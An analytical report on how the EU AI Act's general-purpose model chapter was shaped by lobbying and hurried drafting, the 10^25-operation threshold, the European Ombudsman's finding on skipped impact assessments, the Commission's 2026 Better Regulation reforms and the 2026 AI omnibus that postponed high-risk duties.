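OpenAI's lobbying is the best documented, because TIME magazine obtained the Commission's records through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels and expressed concern that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told TIME that they did not say what good regulation would look like. In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. It argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, and opposed an amendment that would have made systems high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. OpenAI also wanted to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a long reassessment, and wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.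 In March 2023, it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to officials.

Parliament's text of June 2023 omitted the amendment that OpenAI opposed and included an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights concluded that the company got what it asked for. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments and that the Act had changed a great deal since.

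The documents establish what OpenAI wanted, whom it told and when, but not that it caused the changes. Microsoft and Google were also pressing for lighter duties, and OpenAI's white paper went to the Commission and the Council, whereas the text that matched its requests was Parliament's. The published papers contain no evidence of how the argument reached Parliament's drafters. The large companies also lost an important point. Microsoft and Google had argued that the heaviest duties should fall on firms that put AI to a high-risk use, but the final Act gives model developers duties of their own.

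*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a mid-November paper by France, Germany and Italy, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do, its limits and its test results. The three governments opposed "un-tested norms" and a two-tier system. They wanted no sanctions at first, and would add them only after repeated breaches and an impact assessment. Their argument was partly about the lack of evidence for the rules they opposed, but they published no assessment of their own proposal either.

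The three governments failed to stop the two tiers. But the draft the presidency circulated about ten days later, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), resembles their requests in several ways. It let companies comply through codes of practice, included a footnote to remind the drafters to mention model cards, and delayed fines until after a transition period. The presidency told ambassadors that the draft contained "only very limited obligations". In the final Act, the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026, a year after their duties began. Transition periods are common in EU law, so the delay alone is weak evidence of the governments' influence. The timing and the content together make it very likely that they weakened the chapter.

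Mistral, a French start-up that develops its own models, probably influenced France's position, but the evidence is limited. IAPP and Taylor Wessing both link the governments' resistance to the worries of domestic AI firms. That is a plausible motive, but no published evidence ties Mistral to a particular line of the Act. The last known change to the threshold lowered it, which probably went against Mistral's interests because a lower threshold covers smaller developers. However, firms below the threshold ended up with fewer duties than the November draft would have given them.

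Outsiders had some of this information in time to use it. The news outlet Table.Media obtained a copy of the three governments' paper, and AI experts wrote to the German government to object on 28 November. The next day Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three countries not to give in to the industry's claims (ANSA, *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act*, 2023). But OpenAI's white paper became public nine months after the company sent it and six days after Parliament voted. The presidency's draft bore the Council's "LIMITE" marking, yet two days after the deal Philipp Hacker, a law professor, referred to an "Art. C(4)", which matches the draft's provisional lettering. Some version had evidently reached people outside the institutions. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), Hacker still had to guess at the open-source exemption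 and wait for the final text to learn whether firms that only fine-tune a model (adjust it with further training) would face the new duties.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The strictest duties in the chapter apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Under Article 51, models are classified mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. If training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

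For most language models, a common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore comes to

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 operations.

An estimate based on the hardware should be close to that. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 30% of that speed, would take about 39 days to perform 10^25 operations. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) allow both methods.

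A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no such risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

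The presidency's draft of 28 November put the line at 10^26. Hacker gave it as 10^25 on 10 December. Negotiators therefore made the change within twelve days at most, and probably during the first night of the trilogue, when they agreed the rest of the chapter's terms. Other parts of the chapter changed between that draft and the published Act too:

| Provision | Presidency's draft, November 2023 | Published Act, July 2024 |
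|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | Triggers a presumption by itself | One of the criteria for designation by the Commission |
| How the Commission can change the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
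| Following an approved code of practice | Gives a presumption of compliance | Gives no presumption |

Neither number has much evidence behind it. The presidency gave no calculation or source for 10^26. It may have taken the figure from the US executive order on AI, which had used it for a reporting duty four weeks earlier. After the deal, the Commission told journalists that 10^25 was an initial figure meant to capture the current generation of frontier models. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the Commission also said lawmakers had not discussed whether the figure would cover any existing model, such as GPT-4 or Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile, since choosing a threshold to capture current frontier models requires some idea of which models those are. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*,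 on the same briefing, found it completely unclear who the stricter rules applied to.

The Future Society, a think tank, had estimated that even for models around 10^24, compliance would add roughly 1% to development costs. Hacker used that study to argue for lowering the threshold to 10^24, which would have covered GPT-3.5 and the first Claude, and thought that 10^25 caught only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others. By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expected that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it anticipated. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) reasoned that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million.

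Clark's prediction has held up better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that one model had been officially reported above the threshold by July 2024 and that a few more were estimated to exceed it. By early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put the number at around 20. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for these models had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Although that figure counts companies rather than models, the gap between their assumption and the actual numbers is widening.

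Parliament and the Council both expected the threshold to become outdated and wanted the Commission to be able to update it as algorithms and hardware improved. They disagreed only about which legal instrument it should use. The presidency told ambassadors that it intended to insist on implementing acts, which involve the member states more closely and give Parliament no veto, but that it expected to have to make concessions. It listed six disputed powers and asked which ones the governments could give up. In the final Act, Parliament got delegated acts for the two powers that determine which models are classed as having systemic risk, the threshold and the criteria for designation. The Council kept implementing acts for approving codes, running sandboxes and setting the procedure for fines. The sixth power disappeared along with its provision.

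On the most technical provision in the chapter, the text moved towards Parliament's position on both the level of the threshold and control over it. This does not fit well with the tendency Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning observed for Parliament to give way to the Council on technical detail. It is still unknown who asked for the threshold to be 10^25.

So far, the Commission has not used this flexibility to change the threshold. In October 2025, a study for its own research centre recommended regular reviews (Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). By February 2026, an internal Commission note had listed a review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, experts and governments were urging an update, but the Commission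 had still not committed to one. A delegated act is faster than a new law, but the Act sets the Commission no deadline for deciding, so an outdated threshold stays in force.

Raising the threshold would release developers of older models from their duties, even though those models are no safer than before. Leaving it unchanged extends those duties to ever more developers, including some well behind the frontier. The European Commission has mentioned adding further thresholds alongside the existing one to avoid this choice.

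The threshold also misses some models. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, so the presumption does not apply. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should be able to designate it anyway because of what it can do. Designation depends on set criteria, and work on those criteria is a low priority for the Commission in 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). A count of training operations also leaves out improvements that developers make by other means, and a company can avoid the presumption by staying just under the threshold without making its model any less dangerous.

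### Faults in the drafting

The deal of 8 December was a political agreement, and officials were still turning it into a finished legal text on 14 December, according to a summary on LexBlog. On 13 March 2024, Parliament voted on a text that its lawyer-linguists had not finished checking for correctness and consistency across the official languages. Parliament later approved their corrections as a corrigendum, and the Council adopted the corrected text in May. Parliament often does this near the end of a term, and such corrections are supposed to leave the substance alone, so the corrigendum is weak evidence of bad drafting.

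The definition of a general-purpose model caused more serious trouble. The Act describes it as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but doesn't say how wide. The Commission set an indicative threshold in its guidelines. Its working paper proposed 10^22 training operations, and the final version raised that to 10^23, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) dates the final version to 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties began to apply. A developer whose model fell between the two thresholds would have spent the spring preparing for rules that probably didn't cover it in the end. The Technology's Legal Edge article suggests that lawmakers may have left the definition vague on purpose so that it could keep up with the technology.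 That is a reasonable aim, but Parliament and the Council can't veto guidelines, so they gave up more control over which developers are covered than over which face the strictest duties.

It was also unclear when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it. Hacker had wanted a presumption that mere fine-tuning does not make a company responsible. A year and a half later, the Commission's draft guidelines proposed a rule of thumb that a company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk if its changes use more than a third of the 10^25 operations that define the category. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, assumed that no existing modification was that large, according to Pinsent Masons. Whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally was still an open question after enforcement began, and *You Don't Have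 to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, September 2026) argued that it may cover them.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) identifies a deeper problem in how the articles fit together. Article 51 seems to classify a model as systemic if it has high-impact capabilities. But the Act separately defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to those capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. Read together, the provisions appear to require both the capabilities and the risk, because otherwise any frontier model would count as systemic, however safe it was.

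The word "specific" is also hard to interpret. If it refers to types of risk unique to the most advanced models, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it covers any risk that advanced models pose, it excludes almost nothing. The study adopts a reading between these two, in which a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. A harm that old and new models cause equally is therefore not systemic, however serious it is. The study gives sexualised deepfakes from ordinary image models as an example of harm that the definition does not cover. Because the most advanced models set the standard, a model can also drop out of the category when a better one appears, even if people use it exactly as before.

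The reference to the Union market is also awkward, because discrimination or damage to public debate may have no clear effect on a market. The study prefers to read "market" broadly enough to include the fundamental rights that EU law protects within it, but acknowledges that the wording leaves this open.

Several of these problems already appear in the November draft. It defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, in the same words as the final Act, and it required the risk to be "specific" to those capabilities. But the draft treated reach in the internal market as a separate ground for classifying a model. The final text moved market impact into the definition of systemic risk, where it looks like a condition that every case must meet. A careful review between November and July might have caught the mismatch, although the negotiators may equally have accepted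 some ambiguity to reach a deal, as participants in other trilogues have described doing.

### The case against waiting

Defenders of the chapter can reply that a law without it would not have covered the most important AI products of the decade. Without it, a company that built a chatbot into a hiring tool would have carried the high-risk duties alone, with little information about the underlying model. Hacker argued on economic grounds in December 2023 that the duty should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, because correcting an error in a thousand products costs more than correcting it once in the model.

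Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the chapter by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the negotiators had dropped the chapter, the Commission would have had to propose a new law to obtain these powers, and the AI Act took three years.

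Postponing the whole Act was also risky. Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and legislation carried over to a new term usually takes much longer. Some governments had already tried to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct, and a new Parliament might have been less willing to resist them. The three governments' alternative would have required developers to publish model cards, but with no penalty at first for failing to do so.

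These are good reasons for including the chapter, but weaker ones for fixing the threshold in a few days without published evidence. The first duties applied 20 months after the deal, and fines became possible a year after that. Lawmakers could have adopted the chapter on the same day and told the Commission to consult, publish its evidence and set the first threshold by delegated act before August 2025, without delaying when models came under the rules. But the governments that had opposed the chapter would have had a second chance to fight it, this time with a veto in the Council over the threshold for the stricter duties.

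## The Ombudsman's finding on laws prepared in a hurry

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models had no impact assessment because negotiators added it after the Commission had finished its assessment of the Act. The Commission can also skip the assessment for its own proposals if it treats the matter as urgent. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found in her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) that the Commission had mishandled this exception for laws on farming, migrant smuggling and corporate sustainability. None of these laws is about AI, but her inquiry is still the main official test of when the Commission may skip its own lawmaking steps, and in April 2026 the Commission wrote new rules on urgency partly in response to it.

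### What the Better Regulation rules require

The Better Regulation rules consist of guidelines from 2021 and a toolbox of detailed instructions for officials. They put into practice the EU treaties' requirement that the Commission consult widely and decide as openly as possible. The Commission must carry out an impact assessment if a proposal is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and there is more than one way to act. In such cases it must also run an online public consultation for at least twelve weeks. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a quality-control body within the Commission, reviews the assessment. The Commission also promised Parliament and the Council, in a 2016 agreement, that it would assess proposals with significant effects.

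The rules allow exceptions "for good reasons", such as political urgency, confidentiality or security, but until 2026 they did not define political urgency. A department that wanted an exception had to request it and give its reasons in the Commission's internal planning system, and the Commissioner responsible for better regulation decided. The department then had to publish an "analytical document", with the evidence and cost estimates, within three months of the proposal. The twelve-week consultation was mandatory only for proposals with an impact assessment, so a department exempted from the assessment did not have to hold the consultation either.

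### Three proposals, three reasons for urgency

Civil society organisations brought the three complaints. Nobody disputed that the proposals would normally have needed impact assessments, but the Commission gave very different reasons for going without them.

In early 2024, farmers in many member states were protesting against EU rules, and some protests had turned violent. The Commission proposed to give farmers more flexibility in meeting environmental conditions, and said it had no time for an assessment because the protests might get out of hand. It consulted only the four main farming organisations, arguing that environmental groups were not "directly concerned" and that it already knew their views.

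The smuggling case covered two proposals. One would strengthen police cooperation through Europol, the EU's police agency, and the other concerned the crime of helping people enter the EU illegally. For the Europol proposal, the Commission wrote that urgent operational needs left it little or no choice of policy. It published no reason for the proposal on illegal entry. It later pointed the Ombudsman to rising migration in 2023, fast-changing smuggling methods and its President's public commitment to act.

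The third case concerned the first of the Commission's "omnibus" packages, which cut back two directives. One requires companies to report on sustainability. The other, which the complaint was about, requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. The Commission called competitiveness a matter of "critical urgency" and argued that companies needed quick relief from demanding duties that were about to apply.

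| | Farm policy | Migrant smuggling | Sustainability omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 15 March 2024 | 28 November 2023 | 26 February 2025 |
| Record of the decision to skip the assessment | None | None | An email that gave no reason |
| Analytical document | More than nine months later | Four and a half and five and a half months later | No finding of delay |
| Law adopted | 13 May 2024 | Not yet, two years later | 24 February 2026 |

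Only the farm proposal moved through Parliament and the Council at a speed that matched the claim of urgency. The omnibus took a year, so a twelve-week consultation would have lengthened the process by less than a quarter. The Commission can't control how fast the other institutions work, and the approaching duties gave it a reason to quickly propose postponing them, but a weaker reason to rewrite them without an assessment.

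The omnibus also had the shortest internal check. Before the Commission adopts a proposal, its other departments normally have ten working days to comment, or 48 hours in urgent cases, although the Secretariat-General, its central administration, can allow less. For the omnibus, they had from Friday evening to Saturday evening. The Commission replied that it had held a technical meeting on the Saturday morning and that every department had commented in time. The European Ombudsman found no record of why the Commission needed to move so fast, and could not conclude that the departments had been able to contribute meaningfully.

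### The Commission's defence and the finding of maladministration

The Commission mainly argued that the Better Regulation rules are policy tools, not binding law, as the rules themselves make clear. They allow exceptions for urgency, and the Commission claimed wide discretion to decide what is urgent. It also said it had enough evidence without new assessments, partly from the ones it had made for the original laws. It added that, in the farm case, Parliament and the Council had confirmed its judgment by passing the law within two months without substantial changes.

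The European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission needs discretion and must sometimes act fast, as it did in the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But she relied on EU case law, under which an authority that publishes rules for its own conduct limits its discretion and can depart from those rules only for reasons compatible with equal treatment. The Commission had used "urgency" for a street protest, a migration trend and a political programme, so in principle any situation could qualify if the Commission's leaders decided it did. She also distinguished emergencies from priorities, which is how the Commission's own website described simplification.

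She also couldn't establish whether the Commission had followed its procedure for granting exceptions. In the farm and smuggling cases, the Commission argued that its leaders had implicitly approved the exception by letting the proposal go ahead. It said departments record exceptions when they plan an initiative, and these had been too urgent to plan. On that reasoning, the most hurried proposals would be the hardest to check afterwards.

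One of the missing records concerned a legally binding duty under the European Climate Law, which requires the Commission to check every proposal against the EU's climate goals and publish the result when it adopts the proposal. The Commission said it had done this for the farm and omnibus proposals, but the Ombudsman found no clear evidence of it in the files.

On 25 November 2025 the Ombudsman concluded that these and other shortcomings, taken together, amounted to maladministration. She did not judge whether the evidence for the proposals was good enough, because she considered that mainly a matter for Parliament and the Council. She recommended that the Commission define urgency, record who requested each exception and why, and explain it to the public. Her recommendations were not binding and dealt with future proposals, and the omnibus became law three months later.

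### The roundtable that replaced a consultation

The Commission told the Ombudsman that other activities had replaced a public consultation on the omnibus. It listed a call for evidence on reporting rules in late 2023, several events in 2024 and two days of meetings in February 2025. The earlier activities dealt with simplification in general. The February meetings took place three weeks before the proposal came out, but the complainants objected that participants did not know what it would contain. The Commission could not explain how it had chosen the participants.

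In *By invitation only*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) examined the participant list of the main roundtable, held on 6 February. The list named 110 organisations, of which at least two-thirds represented business interests and 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Apart from EU-wide associations, the participants came from only 12 of the 27 member states, and more organisations were linked to the United States than came from most individual member states. Twelve participants were not on the EU's register of lobbyists. The organisations that attended made up about 0.5% of all registered organisations, but accounted for more than a tenth of the lobby meetings that the Commission had published since December 2024.

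The Commission did not publish the agenda, the participants or the minutes. Senior officials normally have to disclose their meetings with lobbyists, but not when the Commission asks for the meeting to obtain facts or expertise. Transparency International EU got the list of participants 17 months after the roundtable, through a formal appeal for access to documents. By then the law had been in place for about five months.

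An open consultation might not have produced a more balanced group. When the Commission consulted the public in June and July 2025 for its first yearly review of the AI Act, civil society organisations sent about 10% of the responses, close to NGOs' 12% share at the roundtable. But anyone can answer an open consultation, including groups that officials would not have thought to invite, and critics can see who took part while the law is still under discussion.

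The list is good evidence of who had access, but it can't establish whose arguments changed the proposal. The oil company ExxonMobil met Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner in charge of simplification, the day before the roundtable and later claimed that the due diligence directive had been "modified because of our advocacy". Companies have reasons to overstate their influence, but Kergueno and colleagues observe that the final law cut the scope of both directives and dropped the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, in line with industry demands.

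### How the April 2026 Communication treats urgency

The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026 and set out its new approach on 28 April in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). This Communication is a policy statement, not a law. Its measures took effect immediately, although the Commission still had to rewrite the guidelines and the toolbox. Its promises include more laws with expiry dates.

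The Commission now defines urgency as a situation in which the EU must act swiftly to avert significant harm, meet a legal obligation or "seize a critical opportunity". To distinguish this from mere convenience, it will consider four parameters:

1. shocks or crises that have happened or that it expects, including in foreign relations;
2. the possible consequences of not acting immediately;
3. legal deadlines;
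4. a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

The list begins with "such as", so the Commission can add other grounds. Even without additions, the list would probably cover all three of the Ombudsman's cases. The farm protests were a crisis, the smuggling proposals had political backing, and the omnibus changed duties that were about to apply. Lawmakers also set many legal deadlines themselves, so a start date that they chose too optimistically can later justify a hurried amendment, as with the high-risk duties that the AI omnibus postponed.

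The parameters allow lighter procedures. The Communication also distinguishes major proposals from "targeted" ones, which adjust an existing law without significantly changing its objectives.

| Route | Impact assessment | Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Public input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major proposal | Full | Formal opinion, which can be negative | Call for evidence or questionnaire |
| Targeted proposal | Lighter | Recommendations | Call for evidence or questionnaire |
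| Accelerated route | Where feasible, if significant effects are likely | Recommendations | "In principle", a call for evidence |
| Full derogation | None, but a short analysis within three months | None required | None required |

On the accelerated route, the Commission still tries to assess the proposal and consult the public, but does not commit to doing either. A call for evidence comes at the start, when the Commission has published little about its options. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), Anjinho doubted that a call for evidence was enough and wanted people to be able to comment on the preferred option once the Commission had developed it.

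A full derogation is only for exceptional cases in which the Commission must adopt a proposal in an extremely short time. The Commissioner responsible for better regulation grants it alone, and already decided on exceptions under the old rules. The complainants objected that this Commissioner, who is also in charge of simplification, would rule on exceptions for simplification laws, with no substitute when the proposal is the Commissioner's own. Alemanno points out in Verfassungsblog that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board may review the evidence behind an urgent proposal but not whether the proposal was urgent.

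After a derogation, the Commission must publish a staff analysis with the proposal or at most three months later. The analysis must define the problem, explain the chosen approach and assess the main effects, including costs, benefits and consistency with climate goals. This improves on the old rules, which set no minimum content. In February the Commission also promised a summary of what stakeholders said, but it left that out in April.

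The three-month limit is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the analysis, which is to inform the people who vote on the law. Parliament and the Council adopted the farm law 59 days after the proposal. If the Commission had published its evidence on the last day allowed, the evidence would have appeared a month after the law passed.

On 23 June 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the three cases. She welcomed the Commission's "overall constructive" reply, but found the term "political context" too vague and thought urgent lawmaking could still become the norm. The Commission had promised to record the requests for exceptions that its departments send upwards. In her cases, however, the pressure had come from the top, and she saw no specific measure to address that. In the Communication, the Commission does promise to document "all derogations", which could cover orders from the top if it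 reads the phrase that way. She will use future complaints to assess how the Commission applies the new rules.

### Amendments that nobody assesses

In the Communication, the Commission also criticised Parliament and the Council. Both had undertaken in the 2016 agreement to assess their own substantial amendments when they thought it appropriate and necessary. The Commission says that Parliament used to carry out some of these assessments but no longer does, and that the Council has never done one. Dionigi and Koop had already found that Parliament carried out very few in the years up to 2016.

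Parliament has commissioned substitute impact assessments for some proposals that the Commission had not assessed, as the complainants in the smuggling case noted. But these examined the Commission's text, so they don't cover changes that Parliament and the Council make afterwards.

The Commission suggests that the three institutions first agree on what counts as a substantial amendment. The institution proposing one would then estimate its effects and present them in a short template. To estimate paperwork costs, the Commission recommends the standard cost model, which multiplies the time a task takes by the hourly cost of labour, the number of organisations affected and how often they must do it. If 5,000 firms each spent ten hours a year on a new report, at €40 an hour, the cost would be €2 million a year.

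Such a calculation suits a reporting duty, but it can't measure the harm a rule prevents. The Commission's examples of substantial amendments all involve higher costs or a wider scope, such as extending a law to small firms. An amendment that removed a safeguard would usually save money, so negotiators could more easily treat it as minor.

The plan also assumes that each amendment has an author. In a trilogue, the final compromise may be a number that no institution proposed, like the limit of 147 grams for vans, which nobody assessed. The threshold for the most powerful AI models is a similar case, because it is still unknown who asked for the final figure. To catch such cases, someone would have to assess the compromise text in the fourth column of the negotiating table before the vote. Parliament and the Council would have to agree to this and to the rest of the plan, because the Commission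 can't impose it on them.

### Supporters, critics and the revised rules

The Commission says the reform would produce more impact assessments, because shorter ones would free staff to assess proposals that now have none. Dombrovskis made a broader argument for speed in *Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis on plans for simpler, clearer and better enforced EU rules*, saying that "Brussels must deliver results, not just rules". Eunews (2026) reported that national leaders had already committed themselves, at a retreat in February 2026, to the competitiveness agenda behind the plan.

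Parliament's legal affairs committee had also voted 17 to 4 for lawmaking that does more for competitiveness, before the Communication came out. Tuida News' *MEPs want to boost EU competitiveness through better law-making* quotes the committee's rapporteur, Jörgen Warborn, as calling for proportionate, evidence-based rules. Warborn had also led Parliament's work on the sustainability omnibus. The vote shows support for simpler laws, but not necessarily for skipping assessments to get them.

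Business groups do not all hold the same view either. Companies and business associations sent 122 of the 288 responses to the Commission's call for evidence on the reform. According to the Commission, respondents overall wanted the Better Regulation tools strengthened, though they also complained of long and overlapping consultations. In November 2026 SMEunited, which represents small firms, said that the simplification agenda was not delivering for them, according to EUbusiness' *Commission Work Programme 2027* (2026). It was objecting to the Commission's withdrawal of a proposal against late payment, not to the urgency rules. Small firms do have reason to care about access, though. The Commission had justified the omnibus partly as relief for small firms, but they and their representatives accounted for less than 4% of the lobby meetings that Dombrovskis, his staff and Warborn held, according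 to Kergueno and colleagues.

Critics of the reform include campaigners who want stricter laws and free-market analysts who want fewer. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group that Alemanno founded, objects that the Commission has set no objective legal test for urgency and no special rules for omnibus laws. Alemanno argues that the "political context" parameter again allows the self-made urgency that the Ombudsman criticised, and that the EU courts have not accepted it as a reason to skip steps. By July, 58 organisations had asked the Commission to revise the changes, according to *Alertan de que la reforma de Legislar Mejor de la UE debilita* (Arantxa G., 2026).

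Saravakos (2026) argues from a free-market position in *Speed Over Substance* that the EU's main problem is badly prepared law. In a sample of directives from 2022 to 2024, only about 62% of the impact assessments described economic effects and 61% estimated costs. Member states write fewer than half of all directives into national law on time, so faster work in Brussels would not remove the longest delay. This delay is less relevant to the AI Act, which applies directly. Saravakos acknowledges the opposing argument that the volume of EU rules is costly, especially for small firms.

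The European Economic and Social Committee, where employers, trade unions and other groups advise the EU institutions, is between the two camps. At a debate with Dombrovskis in September, it supported simpler rules but asked for stronger evidence and more democratic scrutiny, according to its *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026).

Much of this disagreement depends on what the accelerated route will replace. The public gains some evidence and a chance to comment if the Commission uses it for proposals that would otherwise have had no assessment, like the three the Ombudsman examined, but loses a full assessment and twelve weeks of consultation if the Commission uses it for proposals that would otherwise have had them. A yearly count of proposals by route would help settle the question, and the Commission could compile one from the records it has promised to keep.

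Kergueno and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the rules were still being revised. The Commission seems to have issued at least part of the revision by 8 December, when Penfrat (2026) shared a statement by ClientEarth, an environmental law group. The statement attacked a "new Better Regulation handbook" for weakening scrutiny and sidelining independent experts. The Ombudsman had said in June that she could not assess the parameters for urgency until she saw their final wording and how the Commission used them.

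## The 2026 AI omnibus and the postponed duties

On 19 November 2025, six days before the Ombudsman published her finding, the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, again without an impact assessment. This time it justified the omission by arguing that the amendments were technical and left no real options to compare, rather than by pleading urgency. Less than four months later, the member states' governments replaced one of the Commission's main choices, on when the high-risk duties should start, with another. Parliament did the same.

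### Why the dates moved

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In its proposal, the European Commission explained that companies would not have what they needed to comply by then. The harmonised standards were late, and member states were behind in designating the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would certify systems. The Commission's own guidance was also late, with twelve sets of guidelines still in preparation, including one on how to tell whether a system is high-risk. The European Parliament and Council repeated the main reasons in the final law and concluded that the extra costs of keeping the original date were not justified.

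A company can comply without a standard, but it must then work out for itself what the Act means by, say, adequate human oversight, and hope that the authority agrees. Large firms can pay lawyers to do this. The small-firm association SMEunited argued that its members needed to be able to rely on standards and official guidance before the duties began, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026).

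Public institutions and standards bodies caused most of the delay, but the people assessed by systems such as hiring tools and exam scorers lose protection. The duties start sixteen months later for the listed uses and twelve months later for products. Part of that loss is permanent because of the omnibus's generous reading of the exemption for systems already on the market. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling new units of the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly.

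### Eight months from proposal to law

The Commission had put the AI amendments in a separate regulation from its changes to data and cybersecurity law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) attributed the split to the August deadline.

| Date | Step | Vote (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission publishes the proposal | |
| 13 March 2026 | National ambassadors agree the Council's mandate | |
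| 18 March | Parliament's two lead committees adopt their report | 101, 9, 8 |
| 26 March | Plenary adopts Parliament's mandate | |
| 28 April | Trilogue fails after twelve hours | |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a provisional deal | |
| 13 May | Ambassadors approve the deal | |
| 2 June | Committees approve the deal | 93, 4, 15 |
| 16 June | Plenary approves the deal | 423, 57, 174 |
| 29 June | Council adopts the regulation | |
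| 24 July | Publication | |
| 27 July | Entry into force | |
| 2 August | Original start of the high-risk duties | |

The omnibus took eight months, and the original Act took almost five times as long. The comparison is a little unfair, because the omnibus only amended an existing law. Still, besides moving dates, it narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, gave the Commission's AI Office more systems to supervise, and added the ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent.

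The institutions saved time mainly in preparation and negotiation. The Commission published its proposal 36 days after its last call for evidence closed, and the negotiators reached a deal six weeks after Parliament adopted its mandate.

The institutions still nearly missed the deadline. They had scheduled only two trilogues, the last on 28 April (Casovan, 2026, *AI Act Omnibus*). Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the new dates. But the talks broke down at about two in the morning over AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). Parliament wanted the safety laws for those products to govern that AI, so that the high-risk duties would no longer apply to it directly. The Council and the Commission resisted.

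The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had recently backed lighter rules for industrial AI, and Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, an Italian member of Parliament, warned that the change would split the Act into twelve sets of compliance rules. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards bodies' work on AI, hoped to avoid any structural change because it would invalidate some of the foundations of several years' work. That could have further delayed the standards, whose lateness was the main reason for the omnibus.

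Companies now had to consider that the original date might still apply. Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, complained that European companies that "did their homework" were facing chaos. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, took the failure as a sign that "the democratic process is working as it should", because industry would get another hearing.

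Everybody needed the postponement by August, which probably put pressure on both sides to settle the dispute over products quickly. They could have passed the new dates separately and given the product question its own timetable, perhaps with an impact assessment. Instead, they kept the two together and reached a deal at 4:39 a.m. on 7 May, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The deal removed only machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For the other products, the Commission can limit the Act's duties where another law protects people equally well.

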